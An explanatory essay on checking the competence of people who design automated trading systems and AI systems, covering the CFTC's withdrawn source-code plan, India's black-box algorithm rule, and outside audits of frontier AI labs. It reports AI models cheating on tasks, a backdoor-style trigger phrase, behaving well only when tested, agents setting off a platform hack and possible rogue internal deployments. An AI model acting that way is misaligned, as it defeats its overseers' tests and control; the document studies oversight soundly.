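A contract can require a maker to hand over a system's logs, but logs record only what the system did, and the maker may still refuse to explain how the system decides. In trading, that refusal is usually reasonable. If rivals learn that a strategy buys certain shares every Friday, they will buy them on Thursday and the profit will disappear. According to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016), source code, the program as programmers write it, is usually an automated trader's most valuable asset.

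Traders who have only been lucky, or whose software has no working loss limit, will call their code a trade secret, just as competent traders do. If good and bad designers refuse to disclose their code equally often, a refusal is not evidence of competence or incompetence. The US futures regulator proposed to give itself access to the code. India's securities regulator lets sellers keep their methods secret but requires more of those who do.

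### The American proposal

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. It began work on rules for automated trading after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share and futures prices fell and recovered extremely fast, and after Knight Capital's accident in 2012. In November 2015 its commissioners voted unanimously to propose rules, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading*.

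More firms that traded their own money with algorithms would have had to register. Each firm covered by the rules would also have had to keep a "source code repository" with copies of all the code in live use and a record of who made each material change, when and why. The CFTC's ordinary record-keeping rule would have applied to the repository, so staff could have inspected it without a subpoena.

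After many objections, the CFTC revised the plan in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). Staff would have needed a subpoena or a "special call" to see the code, and the commissioners themselves would have had to approve either one. The CFTC typically uses subpoenas to investigate suspected violations. A special call would have let its market-oversight staff examine code after an unusual event even if they suspected no violation. Firms would have had to keep their code, change records and logs for five years.

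The revised rules would have applied to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months. About 50 of these would have been newly registered, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal*. The CFTC expected the rules to cover about 120 firms, while some commenters had feared that the original version would cover thousands.

The CFTC wanted access to trading code mainly to understand market disruptions. It said it had never wanted routine access or a central store of everyone's code. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that without the code, regulators would face the "impossible task" of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data. The Knight accident supports this argument, because a list of Knight's trades would have shown that its router was out of control, but not that the cause was an abandoned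 function with a broken counter.

The 2015 version would also have produced good evidence about individual designers, because a useful work record consists largely of who changed what, and why. The 2016 version was weaker because it would have required firms to keep change records and logs only if they already produced them in the ordinary course of business, so a careless firm might have had nothing to hand over.

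### Theft, searches and unreadable code

Many commenters worried that hackers could steal trading code from a government server. The CFTC replied that its staff could inspect code at the firm's offices or on a computer with no network connection. This would have greatly reduced the risk from hackers, but it would have done less to stop an official who later joined a trading firm from using what they remembered of a rival's strategy. Officials who disclose trade secrets face fines, dismissal or prison under federal law, but it would be hard to prove that someone had used a remembered idea.

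Others argued that the 2015 plan violated constitutional protections. A subpoena's recipient can challenge it before complying, and the special call seemed to remove that safeguard. The revised proposal passed two to one in November 2016. FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, reported that access without a subpoena was the main reason for the vote against. Giancarlo (2016) wrote in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* that the repository requirement undid any public good the rule might achieve. The rule never took effect, so no court decided whether he and the other critics were right about the law.

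Some commenters doubted that the CFTC could understand the code, but that is a better reason to hire programmers than to refuse access. Participants at a CFTC round table in June 2016 made a stronger point, that code alone often isn't enough to explain a trade, because an algorithm's behavior also depends on its settings and on the market data it receives at that moment. The CFTC accepted this and added logs to the records that firms would have to keep.

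Many trading firms also don't have the code, because they rent software from vendors who won't show it to them. The CFTC proposed that these vendors certify that they followed the rules and that the trading firms check whether the certificates were accurate. The bank ABN AMRO and the software company Tethys replied that trading firms may lack the expertise to check. The buyer of the payment agent would have the same difficulty, and an unchecked certificate is no more reliable than the ones that staff signed at Knight.

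### The withdrawal

In June 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to withdraw the whole proposal. In its notice, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the agency also announced that it would not pursue any rule requiring firms to hand over source code without a subpoena. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the proposal wrongly assumed that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, and that its list of controls would have stayed fixed while markets changed. Brian Quintenz, who voted with him, called the plan for access to code "likely unconstitutional".

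The two commissioners who voted against withdrawal wanted to keep parts of the plan. Dan Berkovitz conceded that some elements "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the risk controls and the public comments were worth keeping. Rostin Behnam argued that the market's dislike of a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest. They had a good point, because the plan also required limits on orders before they reached an exchange, which Knight's router had lacked. Those limits would have worked without officials reading any code. Quintenz answered that exchanges and trading firms had already adopted such controls out of self-interest.

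The CFTC proposed three principles for exchanges in place of the old plan and adopted them that December. They require an exchange to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to apply controls to all electronic orders before they trade, and to tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Behnam complained that the principles were three sentences long, compared with more than six pages of rules in the old plan, and that exchanges already did what the principles required. He cited a surge in messages in one interest-rate futures market in 2019, when the volume of data reportedly rose tenfold before the exchange increased its penalties.

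The principles may limit the damage from a bad algorithm, but they provide no evidence about its designer. The CFTC can still subpoena code, usually after it suspects a violation.

### India's rule on undisclosed algorithms

India's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), was dealing with small investors who wanted to buy automated trading strategies. A SEBI study found that algorithms accounted for 97% of foreign investors' profits and 96% of proprietary traders' profits in futures and options in the 2024 financial year, according to Business Standard's *Sebi extends timeline to roll out algo trading rules for retail investors* (2025). These figures are for professionals' algorithms and are not evidence that a small investor can buy one as good.

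SEBI set out its rule in a February 2025 circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (reproduced in full by TaxGuru, 2025). It postponed the start twice because brokers and software vendors needed more time, then made the rule binding on all brokers from 1 April 2026 (SEBI, 2025).

A broker needs an exchange's approval for each algorithm it offers to small investors and for any change to it. Every order carries a code that identifies the algorithm behind it. Exchanges must test the algorithms in simulations, monitor them, and be able to block all orders from any one of them. Investors who write their own algorithms have to register only those that exceed 10 orders per second, the threshold given in the National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025).

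SEBI distinguishes between "white box" algorithms, whose logic users can see and reproduce, and "black box" algorithms, whose logic they can't. A company that sells black-box algorithms has three extra duties:

- register with SEBI as a research analyst
- keep a detailed research report on each algorithm, and confirm to the exchange that it has done so
- register the algorithm as a new one, with a new report, whenever its logic changes

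The circular does not require the provider to show the report to the exchange, the broker or the investor. Zerodha, one of India's largest brokers, says in *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations* that providers will have to publish a report periodically, but the circular only mentions keeping one. SEBI can inspect a research analyst's records, so it could presumably ask for a report. It therefore obtained some of what the CFTC failed to get, although a report is only the provider's description of its method.

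Algorithm providers act as the broker's agents, and the broker is responsible for every order that comes through its connection (Finsec Law Advisors, 2025). Brokers therefore have good reason to examine providers, and SEBI requires them to do so before taking one on.

NSE also requires a research analyst who wants to offer a black-box algorithm to become an approved provider, and it bars providers from hosting other analysts' black boxes. A software company therefore can't offer its algorithm under an outside analyst's registration, but it could still hire a qualified analyst who doesn't understand its code.

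### What a research analyst has to know

Under SEBI's 2014 regulations, an applicant for registration as a research analyst must have a degree or professional qualification and pass an exam from the National Institute of Securities Markets, a training body that SEBI set up. If a company applies, the people who do its research must meet these requirements. The exam covers how to analyse a company and its industry, how to value shares, and the rules on research. Analysts must also disclose conflicts of interest and keep records, and SEBI can suspend or cancel their registration.

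These requirements suit someone who recommends shares. They are also of some use to an algorithm's designer, because an analyst who understands risk should recognise a strategy that is likely to collapse in a crash. But candidates don't have to write a program, test one on past prices, or decide what it should do when the connection to the exchange fails. As with FINRA's exam for algorithm designers, the firm is left responsible for the software.

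The research report could be a better check than the exam, because its author has to explain why the strategy should work, and a designer who can't has probably found a pattern by chance. However, the designer could have an AI model write the report, and the circular doesn't require anyone to read it.

NSE judges the providers themselves on their background, infrastructure and systems, among other things, according to its page for applicants. Providers must also declare any cyber or adverse technical incident from the previous three years. They make the declaration on their own letterhead, and no auditor has to check it.

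### Early effects in India

The rule has applied to all brokers for only eight months, and there is little evidence about its effects. NSE announces each newly approved provider in a notice. For example, NSE's *Algo Provider* (2026) announced that Modern Algos was approved for both white-box and black-box algorithms. Of 15 providers NSE approved between November 2025 and July 2026, 12 could offer only white-box algorithms, one could offer only black-box algorithms and two could offer both.

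These 15 are only some of NSE's approvals. The pattern may mean that providers would rather disclose their logic than register as analysts, which would benefit buyers. It may also mean that most providers sell simple strategies they don't need to keep secret, or that sellers of black boxes are still waiting for their registration. It's impossible to tell which without figures from before the rule.

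The rule has also encouraged brokers to build their own algorithms, according to Mint's *Sebi’s algo rules spark race among brokers to build in-house strategies*. An executive at Kotak Securities expected investors who aren't comfortable with technology to trust a broker more than an outside provider. But when a broker designs the algorithm, no separate company examines the designer before the algorithm reaches the exchange, so the rule may have weakened one of its own checks.

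Investors still have to do much of the checking. *Planning to use algo trading?* (Singh and Jerome, 2026) collects advice from people in the business, who told investors to understand a strategy's logic, ask for at least a year of simulated results on past data, and preferably see six months to a year of live results. Investors who buy a black box can't understand its logic. That much live trading is also weak evidence, because it usually takes several years to distinguish even a good strategy from a lucky one.

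SEBI has also banned sellers from promoting algorithms by citing their past or expected returns, according to Chambers' legal guide *Fintech 2026* (2026). This should stop sellers from advertising only their luckiest strategy.

The rule does not distinguish between algorithms that follow fixed instructions and those that use a trained AI model. SEBI's chairman said in August 2026 that regulated firms remain responsible for the AI tools they use, according to IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026). By November, SEBI was preparing guidelines on AI in the capital markets, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

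### Checking the method or checking the person

| | US proposal, 2016 version | India's rule for black boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Large automated trading firms | Companies that sell the algorithms |
| What stays secret | Code, unless the CFTC demands it | Logic, with a report on file |
| When an outsider checks | After an unusual event | Before launch and during use |
| After a change | Firm keeps any record it made | Provider registers a new algorithm |
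| Outcome | CFTC withdrew it in 2020 | Binding on brokers since April 2026 |

The CFTC wanted to explain disruptions caused by professionals trading their own money, while SEBI wanted to protect customers who can't judge what they are buying, so a regulator could adopt both approaches. The American plan would have produced detailed evidence about a few designers, mostly after something had gone wrong. India's rule produces some evidence about every black-box provider before it sells anything, though that evidence is mostly about knowledge of finance.

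The most useful part of India's rule for judging competence may be the identifying code attached to each order. It gives the exchange a record of how each algorithm behaved, which the designer neither wrote nor selected. The record also restarts when it should, because a black box with changed logic counts as a new algorithm. If an exchange shared these records with brokers, which the circular doesn't require, the brokers could see a provider's abandoned algorithms as well as its successful ones.

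The circular doesn't specify whether retraining an AI model counts as "any change in the logic", which would require re-registration. If it does, a provider that retrains its model every week could need 52 new registrations and 52 new reports a year. An exchange could instead decide that retraining leaves the logic unchanged, and the provider would never have to register again however differently the model behaved.

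### What code shows about its designer

An expert who reads the code of conventional software can see many of the decisions that matter. A careful reader could have found Knight's abandoned function and unenforced trading limit, or the reason Uber's test car lost track of a pedestrian's movements. These were designers' choices or oversights, so they are good evidence about competence.

Reading the code in a repository would not have revealed the mistake that set off Knight's accident, because the problem was that one server was missing the new code. An inspector also can't learn from code alone how quickly the team would respond to a fault. Change records and interviews are better for that.

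Code is much less informative when the method is a trained model. The designers write a program that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits the data. That program may be almost identical for an excellent model and a useless one. The CFTC's definition of source code included the "parameters used to carry out the trading", which would cover the weights on a plain reading. But a person who reads the weights can't tell what the model will do in a market crash.

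The training data and test records are more revealing. Suppose a designer trains a model on prices from 2015 to 2024 and then reports excellent results for 2022. The test is worthless because the model was trained on 2022 prices. A buyer who gets only the results might never notice, but an expert with the training program and the dates of the data could spot the error quickly. Making such a basic mistake is strong evidence against the designer, while avoiding it is weaker evidence in the designer's favour.

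The payment agent is easier to inspect than a trading model if its maker built it on another company's language model. The maker probably doesn't have the model's weights and made none of the decisions behind them. It chose the agent's instructions, tools, access to the bank account, payment limits and tests, and a specialist could probably read most of these in a few days. If a plain-language instruction were the only protection against a large payment, as it was for Lemkin's database at Replit, the specialist would see that almost immediately.

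### Ways to check without full disclosure

Inspectors can read code without the maker handing it over. Under the CFTC's 2016 plan, officials could have read it at the firm's premises. A buyer and a maker could likewise agree on an independent expert to read the code on an offline computer in the maker's office. The expert would take no copies and report only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether a conventional program outside the language model enforces the daily payment limit. US courts often use a similar arrangement in patent cases, where each side wants to keep its code from the other.

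The expert also has to know that the code on the screen is the code in use. The maker can help by publishing a hash of each release. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file, and it will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. It reveals nothing useful about a large program's contents. If the maker later shows the expert a file with the same hash, the expert knows that nobody has changed it. Someone must still compare that file with the program that is running, which is easier under NSE's rules because providers' strategies have to run on the broker's servers.

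In an escrow arrangement, the maker deposits its code with an independent agent, who releases it only in circumstances specified in the contract. Buyers mostly use escrow so that they can maintain software if the supplier goes bankrupt. It can also preserve evidence if the contract lets an agreed expert examine the deposit after an unexplained loss, because the maker can't alter that copy first. The agent should confirm that the deposit is complete, ideally by building a working program from it, and the maker should add a new deposit with every release.

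Escrow has some of the problems that commenters raised about the CFTC's plan, since an escrow agent that holds many companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. It also works less well for AI agents built on another company's model. The payment agent's maker could deposit its instructions, settings, tests and logs, but not the language model, and the model's owner might retire that version before anyone needed to reproduce the fault.

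Buyers and regulators can also test a system without seeing inside it. Trading Technologies, a software vendor, told the CFTC that testing requirements should focus on a program's output, and India's exchanges already run simulations and regular mock trading sessions. Testing is the only one of these methods that shows directly how a trained model behaves. But it can miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, and a dishonest designer can make a program behave well whenever it detects a test. Volkswagen did this with the software in its diesel cars, which passed emissions tests while polluting far more on the road.

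A buyer of the payment agent could combine these methods at modest cost. It could stage its own frauds and outages, have an expert read the payment controls at the maker's office, and ask for a hash of every release. The maker may have good reasons to withhold the instructions that make its agent better than its competitors'. It has much less reason to stop an expert from checking whether the payment limit works, because the check would reveal almost nothing a rival could copy. Refusing that check should therefore count against the maker.

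## Outside assessors at AI companies

Outside assessors at the largest AI companies now test models before release, read internal documents and sometimes interview staff. An expert who reads a supplier's payment controls at its office does similar work on a smaller scale. Assessors can see things that don't show up in an exam, a portfolio or a public failure. But readers who can't see the same material have to trust them, so it matters who they are, how much the company shows them and who pays them.

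### The EU's qualifications for testers

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out what qualifies someone to test an advanced AI model. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

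Signatories promise that their testing teams will combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The code lists three indicative qualifications:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that experts have reviewed or that many people use
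- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or related work

The best evidence of an assessor's competence is probably a method that other experts have had a chance to find fault with. Years of experience are weaker evidence, because they barely predict performance. These criteria are only indicative, so a company could accept other evidence.

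The code also says that testers should get enough access, computing power and time, and suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Companies may not store or analyse what outside evaluators type into a model, or what it replies, without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise a company could learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own, with two exceptions. They can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to, and no riskier than, one that has already been through the process. They can also do without them if they searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and still failed to appoint anyone adequately qualified. In that case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the model's risks are acceptable.

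The second exception is open to abuse, because the company makes the first judgement about who is qualified. But the exception would be hard to do without. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous external evaluations, and a bad evaluation could be worse than none if it reassured people.

The code applies these qualifications to people who test models but not to those who build them, and EU law doesn't describe a qualified designer. The AI Act's own duties on competence are much vaguer than the code's. Besides the duty on AI literacy, which has been weaker since July 2026, the Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't list any qualifications. This duty, like the others for high-risk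 systems, will have little effect before December 2027.

### What a company can show an assessor

The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make it more precise by treating access to the model, information about the model, and time as separate categories.

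With black-box access, assessors can send the model messages and read its replies, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and lets assessors train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives assessors full access to the model, including its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a message.

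The information covers training data, the released product's settings and tools, the company's own test results, and its safety measures. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | Topics left out of the training data; the model's standing instructions; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
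| AL2 | Grey-box | Detailed methods of the internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports; detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

They read the EU code as requiring at least AL1, and think companies can clearly achieve AL2. In January 2026 they knew of no case in which outside evaluators had used white-box access to a closed commercial model.

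More of one kind of access often can't make up for too little of another. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message contains a particular phrase. Assessors who can only send messages will probably never type that phrase, even if the company tells them everything about the training data. Assessors with white-box access are more likely to find the fault, but they would need time to look.

The company's own test reports may be the most useful item on the list for judging its staff, because they show which questions the staff asked and how they handled awkward results. Companies have sometimes offered much less. OpenAI once gave the testing organisation METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. An assessor could not judge from that statement how carefully OpenAI's staff ran their tests.

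### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far a reader can rely on an audit. The levels depend on the auditors' access, how long they stay and how much they accept without checking.

| Level | What auditors rely on | Length | What they could still miss | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
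| AAL-1 | The company's statements, black-box tests and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box tests, internal records and staff interviews | Months | Problems in areas they did not sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | White-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Years | Very sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
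| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates assumed that large investments would be made soon. In the same paper, Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. They put the best existing practice at AAL-1 and recommend that level as a minimum for advanced AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI and would gain if companies bought more audits.

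At AAL-1, auditors would typically report that they had tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding is about the system, and the auditors learn little about how the company's staff work because they mostly accept what the company tells them.

At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests to check that staff ran them as described. They also compare release checklists and decision records with what people say in interviews. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose sloppy safety work and staff who report only their favourable results. The auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

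AAL-3 and AAL-4 are mainly designed to catch deception, such as a company hiding a large training run. That matters for a treaty between countries, one use the paper suggests for AAL-4. But an honest company can be incompetent, and an outsider who mainly wants to know whether its staff are competent would get most of the benefit from AAL-2.

### What happens in practice

Much of the detailed public evidence comes from METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to its list of publications (METR, 2026), its reviews of individual companies since late 2025 have covered only Anthropic and OpenAI.

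Anthropic gave outside evaluators a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is about a quarter of the time the EU code suggests. In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders examine more of its reasoning. It gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for a review in March (METR, 2026).

In another report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR examined the argument using non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. The claim could still be true, but the finding is evidence about the quality of the reasoning that Anthropic was prepared to publish. Someone reading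 only the published version would have had less material for reaching the same conclusion.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR had black-box access to the final model and to a version without safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report.

The result of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the assessors' judgement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers its test unreliable at the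 higher figure. A less careful tester might have missed the cheating and published a figure more than 20 times too high.

METR also went to OpenAI with Redwood Research, another non-profit, after AI agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reports that the investigation was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Assessors who knew less about such records might have stopped after two days with an incomplete account.

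In October 2026, METR published a review of how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. For the review, two researchers with deep access found weaknesses that they could not have found by testing a finished model from outside.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

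METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives an unusually frank account of the assessment's limits. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR noted this only where it thought the omission mattered a lot to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR admitted that its need for good relations with them had affected its judgement calls, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

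Because companies could withdraw silently, the exercise is weaker evidence about those that stayed. If a company that expected a bad result could drop out unnoticed, the companies in the final report will look better on average than those that agreed to start. The report names four companies, but a reader can't tell whether any others withdrew.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators inside the company, with privileges similar to those of employees. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

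Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with now decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. A one-page accord that leading AI executives signed with President Trump in September includes independent evaluation but gives no details on how to do it.

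Audits outside the leading companies are often less independent. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published audits of AI that organisations had built into larger systems. More than half of the documents didn't specify the auditor's role, and most of the audits had no external, independent auditor.

### Who pays the assessors

A formally independent assessor can still have reason to please the company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a scale that rates audits from 0 to 3 by who conducts them. A review by an AI agent or its operators scores 0, one by a second team in the same organisation scores 1, and one by a separate firm that the company hires and pays scores 2. Only a third party such as a regulator or an insurer scores 3. The scale has two other parts, and an audit's grade is the lowest of its three scores, so excellent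 evidence can't compensate for a dependent auditor.

Donors fund METR, and by August 2026 they had committed about $71 million to it over six months. Donor funding removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access to unreleased models and gets free use of their models for its research. Its frank account of the February exercise suggests that dependence on access can influence an assessor even when companies don't pay it.

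*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites work showing that independent researchers who probe models without asking permission can lose their access or receive legal threats. Some researchers have called for a "safe harbour" that would protect evaluators acting in good faith.

Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid relying too much on any one client. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to keep each below 15%. If its only clients were the four companies in METR's exercise, each would provide 25%. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

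The paper also recommends "cooling-off" periods, during which someone who leaves an AI company may not audit it and someone who leaves an auditor may not join a company it audited. The second rule is important because an auditor who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to be lenient. But strict rules would exclude many of the few people who understand these systems. As a compromise, the paper would let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties. Lead auditors also shouldn't own shares in the company, and other team members should disclose any they own.

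None of this solves the problem that the company usually chooses its auditor. The auditor of the energy company Enron approved its accounts before it collapsed in 2001, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures on auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They call for urgent research into other payment models and think that, from AAL-3 upwards, the money must not come from the audited company. Companies could pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, and the fund's managers could also choose them.

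### Who checks that they are competent

In the United States, financial auditors of listed companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. It sets auditing standards, inspects auditors' work and can bar firms from auditing these companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with government-approved standards and a programme to accredit auditors in different specialities. They acknowledge that financial auditing still has conflicts of interest despite the reforms.

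Kalkar and colleagues likewise think that an assessor can't credibly certify its own staff or methods, and that somebody else has to decide who qualifies. Several US laws and proposals have begun to do this.

| Measure | Status | Who approves assessors | Must AI companies use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | State Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | State consumer protection department, up to five in a pilot | No |
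| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | No body named | Yes, large developers every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | US Department of Commerce | Yes, very large developers every six months |

The states that approve assessors don't require AI companies to use them, though Connecticut offers an incentive by letting a company that passes use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. The state that requires audits hasn't named anyone to approve the auditors. The federal bill would require audits and name who approves the auditors.

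California will ask applicants to show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Expertise is harder to prove than methods are to document, so the state could end up approving organisations that describe their methods well but lack expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking whether auditors who receive the same evidence reach similar conclusions, which would be a better check. However, assessors who trained at the same few companies may agree because they all overlook the same things. An oversight body could also plant known faults in a test system and count how many each assessor finds, which would measure competence much more directly than looking at their doctorates.

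### The companies' security concerns

Companies have good reasons to be careful about whom they let in. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator could work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it gives to each possible word. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Someone who assesses several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. The dispute over American regulators' access to trading code involved similar fears.

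Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) reported that in March, attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

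Most of these concerns have practical answers. Assessors can examine much of a model's internals through a controlled connection while the model stays on the company's servers. For the most sensitive material, they can work at the company's offices, using accounts that expire. Different members of a team can be given access to different parts of the material. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which company they are working with, and they refer to it by a codename.

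Outside assessors may eventually be able to test a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system in which a secure chip runs the assessor's test on the model, but so far only on small models that are not in commercial use.

Some of the companies' remedies would make assessors less independent. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having employees watch embedded evaluators and barring those evaluators from working at two companies at once. Engineers may speak less freely to an assessor when a colleague is watching, as Boeing's delegated engineers did when they had to go through their managers. The ban on working at two companies would protect secrets, but an evaluation firm with few staff might then depend on one company for most of its income. Applying the ban to individual evaluators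 rather than whole firms would reduce that risk.

The hardest cases arise when a trade secret is also evidence about safety. For instance, a company might want to hide how its safety filter works when the assessor's main finding is that the filter is easy to get around. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access. The company and the body that oversees assessors would receive the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the assessors examined, the result and its limits. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable verdict, so that a company can't get a better result by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues would go further by having auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

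### What an audit shows about the people

An audit of a company's systems and practices can produce evidence about its staff that a buyer couldn't get alone. Auditors with access to internal records can see whether the staff repeated a test that gave a surprising result, who approved a release over an objection, and whether anyone followed up an earlier incident. They can then interview the people involved and compare their answers with the records. This resembles how British employers assess safety engineers, except that the auditors don't work for the company.

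Outside assessors' findings mostly describe groups rather than individuals. METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research shows that the argument had gaps, but not whether its main author was careless, short of time or overruled. An auditor who finds that a company skipped a safety check may have found a bad engineer or a good one whose manager ignored a warning. A favorable finding is equally hard to attribute to one person.

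Interviews could help if auditors choose whom to talk to, since a company would probably pick its most articulate people. With a designer's agreement, auditors could also record which decisions that person explained and how well the explanation matched the records. None of the audits described here has published such a record, and engineers might be less candid if they thought an interview could affect their careers. Brundage and colleagues report that requiring lead financial auditors to sign their findings has improved results, and they suggest that AI auditors might do the same. This would make a named assessor responsible but would not identify a responsible designer.

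Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about a system may become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that certificates lapse when the facts behind them change. People's skills change more slowly than software, but staff can move to another company, and an audit from before they left gives little information about their replacements.

Nearly all of this effort goes into a few companies and a few catastrophic risks. A firm that wants to buy a payment agent may learn that outsiders have tested the language model inside it. That is useful, but those outsiders didn't examine the maker's payment limits or its handling of forged invoices. An AAL-1 audit of the maker would probably cost more than the agent.

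A smaller assessment would need information from two companies, because the developer knows how it built the model and the maker knows how it used the model. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran an algorithm that an outside company had developed. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency depended on the developer for it and failed to provide complete and reliable data in time. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give some information to companies that build on those models, so a European maker should have at least part of what an assessor needs.

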